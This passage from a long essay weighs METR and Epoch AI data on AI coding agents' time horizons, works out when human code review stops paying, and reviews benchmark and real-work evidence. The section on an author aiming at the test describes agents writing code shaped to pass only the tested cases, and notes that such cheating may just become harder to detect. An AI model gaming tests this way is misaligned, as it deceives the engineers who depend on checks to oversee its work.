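Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines predicted the other three measures best, one for older kinds of model and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. (For time horizons, Epoch AI used the logarithm, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.) If this is right, progress switched to a faster but steady rate when reasoning models arrived in 2024. But some curves that keep getting steeper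 predicted about as well, so the data don't clearly show whether the rate is steady or still rising.

WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not recently focused on training models for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

Epoch AI's analysis is only a partly independent check on METR's results, because METR's time horizons are one of its four measures. The ECI and the mathematics index add some independent evidence, since they use other tests and don't rely on estimates of how long people take. But all three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. They are therefore good evidence about coding tasks that can be checked this way, but weaker evidence about the parts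 of an engineer's job that are hard to score.

A later assessment by METR suggests a second increase in pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on the ECI since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. This result covers only one company, and Lewis's objection fully applies to it, because "twice as fast" means little unless every point on the index represents the same amount of progress. Still, both this result and the time horizons count against a slowdown having begun by late 2026.

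### A forecast that looked too low

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised that to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours.

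Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative, arguing that after ten more months of such progress, agents were unlikely to still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Cotra also doubted that the concept would still make sense at that length, because people usually divide projects of several weeks into smaller tasks. Agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work might handle much larger projects by dividing them the same way.

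The best available measurement is the 27-hour time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. By that measurement, Cotra's January forecast was about right, though it looked too low in March: 27 hours is close to the January median and far below the March guess. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 35 hours by the end of December and 100 hours around June 2027. The comparison with Cotra's forecasts isn't exact, because they were for tasks like those in the old set, and the November figure comes from the new set.

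The change of tasks also makes it risky to combine old and new horizons. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months, which looks like a sharp slowdown, but the most likely explanation is that the old tasks overstated Opus 4.6's horizon, as most of METR's own checks had suggested in March. Doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February would have given about 68 hours by November. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the February range, the same growth would give 30 hours, close to the 27 METR found.

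## If the trend held, when would reading stop paying?

If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, reading would stop paying in about 22 months for code whose failures cost $500,000 each, and it already doesn't pay for code whose failures cost $5,000 each. These figures are illustrative because they rest on invented costs and failure rates, and they extrapolate the trend well past the available data. They are useful for showing which quantities matter most and how much difference a slowdown would make.

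### From 50% success to 99%

An agent with a 27-hour time horizon fails about half of the tasks of that length, so the 50% horizon is of little use for judging when code can go unread. A 99% horizon, the length of task that an agent completes 99 times in 100, would be more useful. METR doesn't report one because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR does expect it to follow much the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons.

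METR's success curve gives a rough estimate. Rearranging the formula from the previous section gives the number of doublings between a model's 50% horizon h and the task length t at which it succeeds with probability P:

log2 h − log2 t = ln(P / (1 − P)) / b

The slope b can be found from two horizons for the same model. The pseudonymous forum user tdko reported METR's first estimates for GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is 5.48 times the second, or 2.45 doublings. At 80% the logarithm on the right is ln 4, or 1.386, so b is 1.386 / 2.45, or about 0.57. At 99% the logarithm is ln 99, or 4.595, so the 99% horizon is about 8.1 doublings below the 50% one, or about 29 seconds for GPT-5. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 29 months after the 50% horizon does.

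The slope is uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes, and the slope is different for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's March 2026 figures give that model a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those figures imply a slope of 0.41, which puts the 99% horizon 11 doublings below the 50% horizon, or 40 months behind it.

Part of that flatness probably comes from the occasional failures on trivial tasks that also inflated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. When METR counted those failures as passes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and the slope rose to roughly 0.64. METR also tried giving all models the same slope. That version predicted results on left-out tasks better than any other curve METR tested, and its figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of 0.58. The calculations below therefore use 0.57, with 0.41 as a pessimistic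 check.

Other curves fit the data about as well but have different tails. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, and the 99% horizon is a seventieth of the 50% one. Later work used Weibull curves, which add a "shape" number. The failure rate falls as tasks get longer if the shape is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, these fits gave shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and Ord has since dropped the idea of a constant rate.

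| Success curve | Doublings between the 50% and 99% horizons | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 6.1 | 22 months |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 6.8 | 24 months |
| METR's curve, one slope for all models | 7.9 | 28 months |
| METR's curve, GPT-5's slope | 8.1 | 29 months |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 10.2 | 37 months |
| METR's curve, Opus 4.6's slope | 11.2 | 40 months |

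The far end of these curves can't be taken literally. Zhao reports a Weibull shape of about 0.37 for the people who attempted METR's tasks, and Ord puts their 50% horizon at about an hour and a half. These figures imply that skilled professionals reach 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. Ord suggests that the human curve is so flat partly because it mixes people of different ability. Tasks that take the same time but differ in difficulty can flatten a model's curve in the same way.

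Researchers disagree about how much that variation matters. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they ignore it. A tenfold cut would add 3.3 doublings, or a year. METR staff replied that their curve already accounts for most of the variation because they fit it to every task of a given length, easy and hard. Moss admitted misdescribing METR's method but kept the lower estimate. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, so it is unclear whether METR's horizons are too long or too short.

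With a slope of 0.57, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 94% of one-hour tasks and reach 99% only on tasks of about six minutes. If the trend held, models would reach 99% on one-hour tasks around the end of 2027 and on eight-hour tasks about eleven months later.

Cutting big jobs into six-minute pieces may not get a team there sooner. A 27-hour job contains about 280 of them. If each had an independent 99% chance of being right and all of them had to be, the whole job would succeed about 6% of the time, compared with 50% for the undivided job. The pieces may also get harder inside a longer job. In Zhao's four experiments on an artificial task, two open models did worse on the same early steps when asked for twice as many steps in total. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. Small pieces help if something checks each one before the next begins,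 but that brings back the work of checking.

### A break-even rule

How reliable an agent has to be depends on what a failure costs. With probabilities attached, Osmani's two costs, of checking and of undoing a missed failure, become a simple rule. Reading a change pays when

c < p × d × L

Here c is the cost of reading the change, p is the chance that it contains a silent failure (a defect that would pass every other check before release), d is the share of such defects that a reader would catch, and L is the loss from one that gets through. The right-hand side is the average loss that reading prevents.

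Suppose reading a change costs $100, the change has a 2% chance of hiding a silent failure, and the reader catches 30% of such failures. If a failure costs $5,000, reading prevents an average loss of $30, so it isn't worth $100. If a failure costs $500,000, reading prevents an average loss of $3,000 and is well worth it. Reading breaks even when a failure costs about $16,700. Two teams with the same agent and equally good engineers can therefore be right to read everything in one case and nothing in the other, because their failures cost different amounts.

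The 30% is loosely based on an Anthropic analysis, cited by Osmani, which found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The reviewer in that analysis was a machine, and people had already missed the bugs. Osmani guesses that code that fails in production often looks fine in the diff, which would keep d low. If readers instead caught 80% of silent failures, near the middle of the range in MIT's course reading, reading the code would pay wherever a failure cost more than $6,250.

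The cost of reading, c, won't stay fixed either. Osmani reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An hour of reading now displaces more output, so c rises as agents improve, even if people read at the same speed. Tools that explain a change could lower it. If they cut c to $20, reading would be worthwhile for any failure costing more than about $3,300.

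Reading also teaches engineers about the program, which the rule leaves out. The value of that learning can be subtracted from c. If reading a change costs $100 and what the engineer learns is worth $80 to the team, the net cost is $20, which has the same effect as the cheaper tools. If the learning is worth more than $100, reading pays even when agents never make mistakes.

Finally, an average p can hide large differences between changes. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning the model passed the task every time or failed it every time. They would have expected about 60% if runs were independent and followed METR's curve. Failures cluster on particular tasks. Suppose all the risk in the example were in a tenth of the changes, and the team could tell which ones. Each of those changes would have a 20% chance of a silent failure,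 so reading them would pay for any loss above about $1,700. Reading the rest for bugs would never pay, because their chance of a silent failure would be zero. The team could then stop reading nine changes in ten without any improvement in the agent, though this would still be short of full delegation.

### What a slowdown would add

In the $500,000 example, reading stops paying once p has fallen 30-fold, from 2% to about 0.067%. With a slope of 0.57, each doubling of the time horizon cuts a small failure rate by about 43%, so a 30-fold drop takes six doublings. With Opus 4.6's flatter slope, it takes 8.3.

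| Pace of doubling | Six doublings | 8.3 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| First takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less | 17 months | 21 months |
| Every 3.6 months | 22 months | 30 months |
| First takes 3.6 months, each later one 20% more | 36 months | 64 months |
| Every 7 months | 42 months | 58 months |
| First takes 3.6 months, each later one 50% more | 75 months | 201 months |

Doubling every seven months, the pace METR measured in March 2025, would be much slower than the current pace, but it would delay the break-even point by less than two years, from late 2028 to mid-2030. The delay is longer if the slowdown compounds. If each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, the sixth takes 27 months and the break-even point moves to 2033, or to the 2040s on the flatter slope. Uncertainty about the slope matters much more in this scenario than when progress is steady, because the flatter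 slope requires extra doublings and those are the slowest.

The first row covers the possibility that growth could also speed up. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) says there is a good argument that time horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite one. In the table, though, a modest acceleration moves the date only five months earlier.

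We can't tell from past results which row is right. Moss fitted four kinds of trend to METR's data, including steady doubling, accelerating growth and a curve that levels off, and found that they fit about equally well but give very different forecasts. Steady doubling reaches a 50% horizon of one month in about September 2028, and one of the accelerating curves reaches it in November 2027. The levelling curve almost never reaches it. A METR researcher objected that the alternatives to steady doubling would probably fit badly if the data went back to 2019. Moss then added the older AI models and reported that the comparison hardly changed.

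### What a plateau would leave worth reading

Progress at any pace in the table eventually reaches the break-even point. If progress plateaus, it might never get there, and what code would still be worth reading depends on when the plateau comes. The next table uses the same $100 cost, 30% catch rate and 2% starting risk, and is based on the assumption that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months from 27 hours and then stops growing for good.

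| Doublings before the plateau | Time until the plateau | 50% time horizon | Chance of a silent failure | Reading still pays if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 27 hours | 2% | $17,000 |
| 2 | 7 months | 108 hours | 0.66% | $51,000 |
| 4 | 14 months | 432 hours | 0.21% | $157,000 |
| 6 | 22 months | 1,728 hours | 0.07% | $485,000 |
| 8 | 29 months | 6,912 hours | 0.02% | $1.5 million |

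Even if AI coding progress stopped now, some changes wouldn't be worth reading. Under these numbers, reading would be worthwhile only for code that could cause a loss above $17,000. Most prototypes and internal tools fall below that threshold, and payment systems fall above it. If progress stopped in early 2028, the threshold would be about $157,000. The amount of reading left would then depend on how much of the world's code can cause a loss that large, which none of the measurements of AI progress cover.

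The longest horizons in the table are also hard to interpret. METR points out in its note that all the tasks in its main set are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months involve working with others. Nguyen and Fithian add that new, longer tasks need not follow the nearly straight-line relationship found so far between human time and difficulty. Over some range of very long tasks, difficulty for AI might rise very little with length, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or it might rise unusually fast.

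### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The six doublings depend on the fitted curve holding at failure rates METR has never measured. The curve approaches 100% success as tasks get shorter or the model improves, but models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. METR therefore tried a version that caps success at 99.5%, partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. The capped version predicted results left out of the fit about as well as the original did.

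If silent failures had a floor like that, p could never fall below 0.5%, and reading would still pay wherever a failure cost more than about $67,000, however long the time horizon became. METR didn't choose 99.5% with much care, and better models may well have higher caps. But whether the $500,000 code ever reaches its break-even point depends on whether there is a cap, and METR's comparison can't establish whether there is one.

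The calculation also assumes that tasks stay the same size, although teams with better agents tend to give them bigger ones. Reading could still stop paying if tasks grew, because each change would take longer to read. If tasks grew exactly as fast as the time horizon, the failure rate per task would stay at 2%. If reading time grew in proportion and the loss from a failure didn't grow, the cost of reading would reach the $3,000 it saves after about five doublings, or 18 months.

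The share of faults that a reader catches, d, could fall too. As agents stop making obvious mistakes, the mistakes that remain may be the ones people are worst at seeing. If d dropped from 30% to 10%, reading the $500,000 code would stop paying after a tenfold fall in p instead of a 30-fold one. At the current pace, a tenfold fall takes about 15 months.

The most doubtful assumption is that silent failures become rarer in step with failures on METR's tasks. A program scores those tasks, so their failures are ones an automatic check can detect, while silent failures are ones no such check detects. Agents that get better at passing checks could produce fewer of both, but they could also eliminate the detectable failures and leave many silent ones. If each doubling of the time horizon reduced silent failures only half as much on a logarithmic scale, by about 25% instead of 43%, the 30-fold fall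 would take 12 doublings, or 43 months even with no slowdown. If silent failures didn't become rarer, reading code would remain worthwhile indefinitely.

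## Do higher scores mean code that can ship unread?

Agents with higher scores write better code, but the scores overstate how often that code is sound. Open-source maintainers reviewed small AI-written fixes that had passed a benchmark's tests and would have rejected about half. Agents also do much worse on the jobs AI companies' staff give them than on METR's scored tasks. Part of this gap looks like a lag of about a year, which further progress would close. Cheating on tests and the gradual tangling of a program's structure are less clearly tied to that progress.

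### Fixes that passed the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives the program with the problem still unfixed, writes a fix, and passes if the fix passes automated tests. To find out whether passing fixes were good enough to accept, METR (2026) paid four maintainers of three of the projects to review fixes as they would any pull request. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of the problems, and 265 of those fixes had passed the tests. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written each fix.

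The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. Even on this lenient scale, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers judging than with the tests.

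Some of the refused fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These faults changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more of its passing fixes to be faulty. With Claude Opus 4, the main change was that fixes that would have failed the tests now passed and had, at worst, poor code quality. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably less tidy code than Anthropic's models.

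The faulty fixes matter most to a team that wants to stop reading code, because they are silent failures that a reader would have caught. Complaints about style matter less, because some of the conventions that make code pleasant to read lose their purpose if no person will open the file again.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human authors can usually correct their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the problems. But the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which they would normally demand. The changes also weren't unusually large, since the human versions averaged about 17 lines, slightly fewer than the median change at Google. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, used 18 jobs whose human versions averaged over 500 lines. Agents again did substantially worse when people judged the whole change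 than when a program scored it.

The newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, about four doublings of the time horizon ago, so the refusal rate for current models could be much lower. The study offers only weak evidence on whether the gap was closing. The maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this could be chance. The difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

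### Are METR's tasks too tidy?

SWE-bench at least takes its problems from working projects. Many of the tasks behind METR's time horizons are more artificial, and Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers the measure beyond repair. Part of the case rests on five differences from real work that Kwa and colleagues listed in their original paper:

| METR's original tasks | Real work |
|---|---|
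| A program scores every result | Some of the result is a matter of judgment |
| The agent works alone | Other people and agents affect the outcome |
| Limits on resources rarely matter | Time, money and computing power are limited |
| One mistake rarely ruins the attempt | One mistake can be very costly |
| Little changes unless the agent changes it | The surroundings keep changing |

METR's tasks are scored automatically, and mistakes on them have few consequences. These two features are the most relevant to whether code can ship unread, because an agent can do well on the tasks while making the kind of error that no test detects and that costs a payments company $500,000.

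Kwa and colleagues also rated their tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues this should have been the headline result. However, these were models from early 2025, and the best had a time horizon of about 50 minutes on the full set.

Defenders of the graph mostly point to its slope. Kwa and colleagues wrote that even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents that do work that takes humans days or weeks. At the current doubling time, a tenfold error would delay those agents by only 12 months.

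Witkin replies that the errors probably vary with task length. Of 35 task families Witkin could identify, 11 had published solutions and the tasks in another 10 were public, so models may have been trained on some of them. Specialists might also finish METR's long tasks far faster than the people METR hired, but they could save little time on very short ones. The longest horizons would then be the most exaggerated, and growth would be slower than it looks.

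The doubling time barely changed in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which is a partial answer, though the reanalysis didn't address public solutions. The slope on METR's own tasks looks fairly reliable, but only data from real work can show whether real work has the same slope.

### What happens on real jobs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) described how coding agents perform inside the company. They finish 46% of the research jobs staff give them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That average covers very different kinds of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

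A success rate of 46% on these jobs suggests a 50% time horizon of two to three hours. METR's best figure for public models is 27 hours, which is 9 to 14 times as long. If the time horizon on real work followed the same trend with a delay, the delay would be 11 to 14 months.

The gap is wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's chart. According to a summary of the results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the 80% horizon on real work is about 9 minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations for the same models are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

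Naam's largest ratios, 177 for Google and 133 for OpenAI, depend on an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. In November, METR measured a horizon of about 27 hours at 50% success. Since 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long, that implies about five and a half hours at 80%. Compared with that estimate, real work at the two companies is behind by a factor of 20 to 36, or 16 to 19 months at the current pace. Naam is right that the extrapolations were far too high for real work, but part of the error comes from the extrapolation rather than METR's measurements.

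Naam answers the objection that some of the delegated jobs may be impossible. If a tenth of them were, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's usual curve, the impossible jobs would more than halve the 80% horizon but shorten the 50% horizon by only about a quarter, so the 50% comparison is safer.

A constant delay wouldn't change the break-even dates in the previous section, because those calculations start from an assumed failure rate on real changes and depend on how quickly it falls from now on. Naam argues that the rate is falling slowly, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew much less between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Faisal says the gap has roughly tripled since June.

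The growing gap is the most worrying evidence here for anyone expecting to stop reading code soon, but it covers only a few months. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows a little more than twofold from June to October. For the gap to have tripled in that time, the extrapolation must have risen faster than METR's trend, or the horizon on real work must have fallen. The horizon on real work could fall without agents getting worse, because people tend to give harder jobs to better agents. Repeating a fixed set of real jobs with each new model would separate the two explanations.

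### Work that no program can score

Kinniment and colleagues tried to measure part of what automatic scoring leaves out by including tasks that call for judgment in their November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

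The models are improving at designing tests. A year ago METR rated every model "clearly below the bar", and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar". The staff still found no design they could use, so the bar must be lower than practical usefulness. The rate of improvement is hard to predict from so few tasks, as Faisal notes, and verbal ratings can't be converted into a doubling time.

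Grading philosophy has little to do with shipping software, but designing tests is much closer, because a team that stops reading code depends on someone having thought of the right things to check. Designing tests also resembles the work engineers do before any code exists, such as deciding whether a request makes sense and what would satisfy it. If agents are only now reaching the borderline on such work, people will probably have to keep doing it for some time after agents can write the code. But people can do it without reading code, so this weakness is a better reason to keep engineers than to have them keep reading code.

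### When the author aims at the test

A test gives good evidence about code only if the code's author wasn't trying to satisfy that test in particular. Suppose the earlier leap-year function has automated tests for 2016 and 2017. An honest author might get the rule for century years wrong, and a test for 2000 would expose the mistake. A dishonest author could write a function that returns "leap year" for 2016 and "not a leap year" for everything else, which passes both tests but is useless. A broad set of tests catches many honest mistakes because they fall in all sorts of places, but an author who writes code just to pass the tests leaves faults in the cases they don't cover.

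Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of an agent's changes are correct and all of those pass the tests. If 20% of the wrong changes also pass, about 98% of passing changes are correct. If the agent shapes its wrong changes to fit the tests and 90% of them pass, that share falls to about 91%, barely above the 90% that were correct before testing. The team would learn almost nothing from the tests, even though the pass rate had risen from 92% to 99%.

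Even a low rate of cheating could justify reading the code. If 1% of changes contained a cheat that no other check caught, and reading each change cost $100 and caught 30% of those cheats, reading would save money when the resulting failure cost more than about $33,000. If 5% of changes contained such a cheat, the threshold would be about $6,700.

Cheating could fall much faster than the time horizon rises, or much more slowly. A company might cut it sharply in one release by changing how it trains the model. But a more capable agent can also find subtler ways to game a test, so detected cheating could fall even if actual cheating didn't. A team that reads none of the code would find it especially hard to tell whether cheating had fallen or just become harder to detect.

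### Rare failures on easy work

A team that reads only its risky changes has to be able to identify them. That is hard if an agent occasionally gets an easy thing wrong for no visible reason, because the change wouldn't look risky. Claude Opus 4.6's occasional failures on METR's trivial tasks look like mistakes of this kind. Newer models may make fewer of them, and an agent that runs its own program will notice some, but the rest would be in code the team had decided was safe to leave unread.

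### How agent-written code ages

A code change can be correct when it ships and still make later changes harder. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting faults in 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) by five AI coding tools. The commits came from 6,299 public GitHub projects, each with at least 100 stars, a mark of users' interest. The researchers used standard programs to scan the code for suspicious patterns before and after each commit. They attributed a problem to the AI if it was new and on a line the commit had changed, then checked whether it was still in the project's latest version.

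About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and they introduced 484,366 problems in total. The share of commits that did so ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini.

| Kind of problem | Share of all problems | Share of commits with at least one | Did AI commits add more than they removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells (poor style that makes code harder to maintain) | 89.3% | 8.5% | No, slightly fewer |
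| Correctness | 6.0% | 0.5% | Yes |
| Security | 4.7% | 1.7% | Yes, about 1.5 times as many |

Most of the correctness problems were references to something that didn't exist. In Firecrawl, a popular web-scraping project, the agent Devin passed a value named "cache" that it had never defined, so the function would crash whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed the bug 42 days later.

Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was nearly the same for problems less than three months old (21.3%) and more than nine months old (22.8%). Projects seem to remove most of these problems early or not at all, although the two age groups also come from different models and projects. The number of surviving problems had passed 100,000 by February 2026, mainly because agents were producing many more commits.

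These figures sound worse for unread code than they are. The study didn't compare agents' commits with human-written ones, so it can't show that agents leave more problems than people do. The scanning programs also reported some problems that weren't real, about 14% of a sample that two of the researchers checked by hand. Most importantly, free software found every problem the study counted. A team could run the same software before each merge and have the agent fix whatever it reported, without anybody reading the code. The projects that kept the faults either didn't run such checks or didn't act on the results.

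The same feature limits how far the study supports shipping unread code. A scanner can detect an undefined name, but it can't detect that a program fails to treat 2000 as a leap year or shows customers each other's invoices. Nor can it easily detect that an agent has solved the same problem in three different places. Agents already remove slightly more code smells than they add, which suggests that they can keep a program tidy in ways a tool can measure, but it is harder to write rules that check the structure of the whole program.

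The evidence on code structure is less encouraging. Liu and colleagues cite research by He and others on 807 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Development sped up only for a while, but the code became more complex and stayed that way. Better agents may cope with more complexity or create less of it. If they don't, each unread change will make the program a little harder for both agents and people to work on. Benchmarks that start every task from a clean copy of a program can't measure this effect. It would show up as agents doing worse in old programs than in new ones, and there are already signs of this. AI barely raised output in the older repositories of the company that ordered a doubling, and Phoenix went back to reading every line on a client's old code.

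## Why might the gains continue or speed up?

Agents will probably keep getting better at coding through 2027, because the training methods behind the recent gains still work and AI now does some of the research that improves them. A speedup is less certain. The best evidence for one comes from inside a single company, Anthropic, which kept most of it secret.

### Practice that a program can score

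A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the source of the model's knowledge. Later training lets the model access that knowledge, and a harness (the software through which an agent edits files and runs commands) lets the model apply it.

For coding, much of the later training is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix the faulty leap-year function, and two of them pass the tests. The training system then adjusts the model so that the choices it made in those two attempts become more likely and the choices in the other six less likely. One choice that led to a pass might be to look up every use of a function before editing it. After training on many tasks, the model carries habits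 like this over to programs it has never seen.

In common versions of the method, the model learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, because it learns from differences between the attempts' results. A model that solves a task 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts. The best practice tasks are therefore ones the model solves some of the time. As the model improves, tasks that were too hard become useful, so the method keeps working as long as developers can find harder tasks.

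Software offers an unusually large supply of tasks that can be checked automatically. Public projects contain huge numbers of past bug fixes, many with tests. A company can restore the program as it was before a fix and use the tests to score the model's attempt, much as SWE-bench does. It can also delete a working function and ask the model to write it again. Thousands of attempts can run at once, and a failed one harms nobody. In medicine, finding out whether a treatment works can take years.

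This kind of practice may help explain why programming and mathematics scores began to rise faster in 2024. But Epoch AI can't separate its effect from that of other changes, because over the same few months companies also began to use more computing power for each answer, and models began to write out their reasoning.

More reinforcement learning has so far brought steady gains rather than sudden jumps. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments that scaling it up greatly could bring eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. Companies did scale it up greatly, but GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, down from 185 in 2024. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later, so the very fast scenario was wrong by about half a year.

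Reinforcement learning rewards any code that passes the tests, including a leap-year function written to fit only the tested years. So it is a good reason to expect higher scores, but a weaker reason to expect fewer silent failures.

### Better base models

Outsiders could only guess whether pretraining was still improving until OpenAI published its own record on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that all AI companies should report a measure called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss.

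A developer calculates a model's loss by showing the model text it was not trained on and looking up the probability it gave to each actual next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code. The table converts the losses reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

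| Loss | Typical probability | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Range where OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

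The new trend covers less than a year, and the comparison has technical weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new ones were longer and OpenAI made no correction, the record understates progress before 2026 and exaggerates the speed-up. OpenAI also admits that the sample of code is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

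Coding ability can grow quickly without much help from pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over much of that period, time horizons grew from about 4 minutes to several hours, mostly through post-training and the move to reasoning models. Better pretraining now gives companies a second source of gains, which makes a plateau less likely. But although loss now falls seven times as fast, the doubling time for time horizons is only slightly shorter than in 2025.

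### Cheaper attempts

Agents could also complete more tasks without any improvement in the model if running them became cheaper. If the price of an attempt fell to a tenth of what it is now, a team could buy ten attempts at a task for the current price of one and keep the first that passes its tests. This would help less than it seems to, because GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near the limit of its time horizon, and more attempts would not have solved those.

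Repeated attempts can also produce more silent failures, in which wrong code passes the tests. Suppose each attempt at a hard task has a 10% chance of being right and a 5% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. A single attempt then passes 15% of the time, while the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts passes is 80%. With one attempt or ten, a third of the passing results are wrong, so the chance of ending up with a silent failure rises from 5% to 27%.

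Lower prices improve reliability more when the savings are spent on checking. Under the earlier break-even rule, a human reader at $100 a change is too expensive for code whose failures cost $5,000 each. An automated check that costs $1 and catches 30% of silent failures would pay for itself on that code even if only 0.07% of changes contained a silent failure. Cheaper attempts also lower the cost of reinforcement learning, which uses huge numbers of them.

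### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies use their own agents to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If that work leads to better agents, which then do more of the research, each round of progress could speed up the next. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to find out how far this has gone.

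Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They estimate that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in pace, based mainly on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

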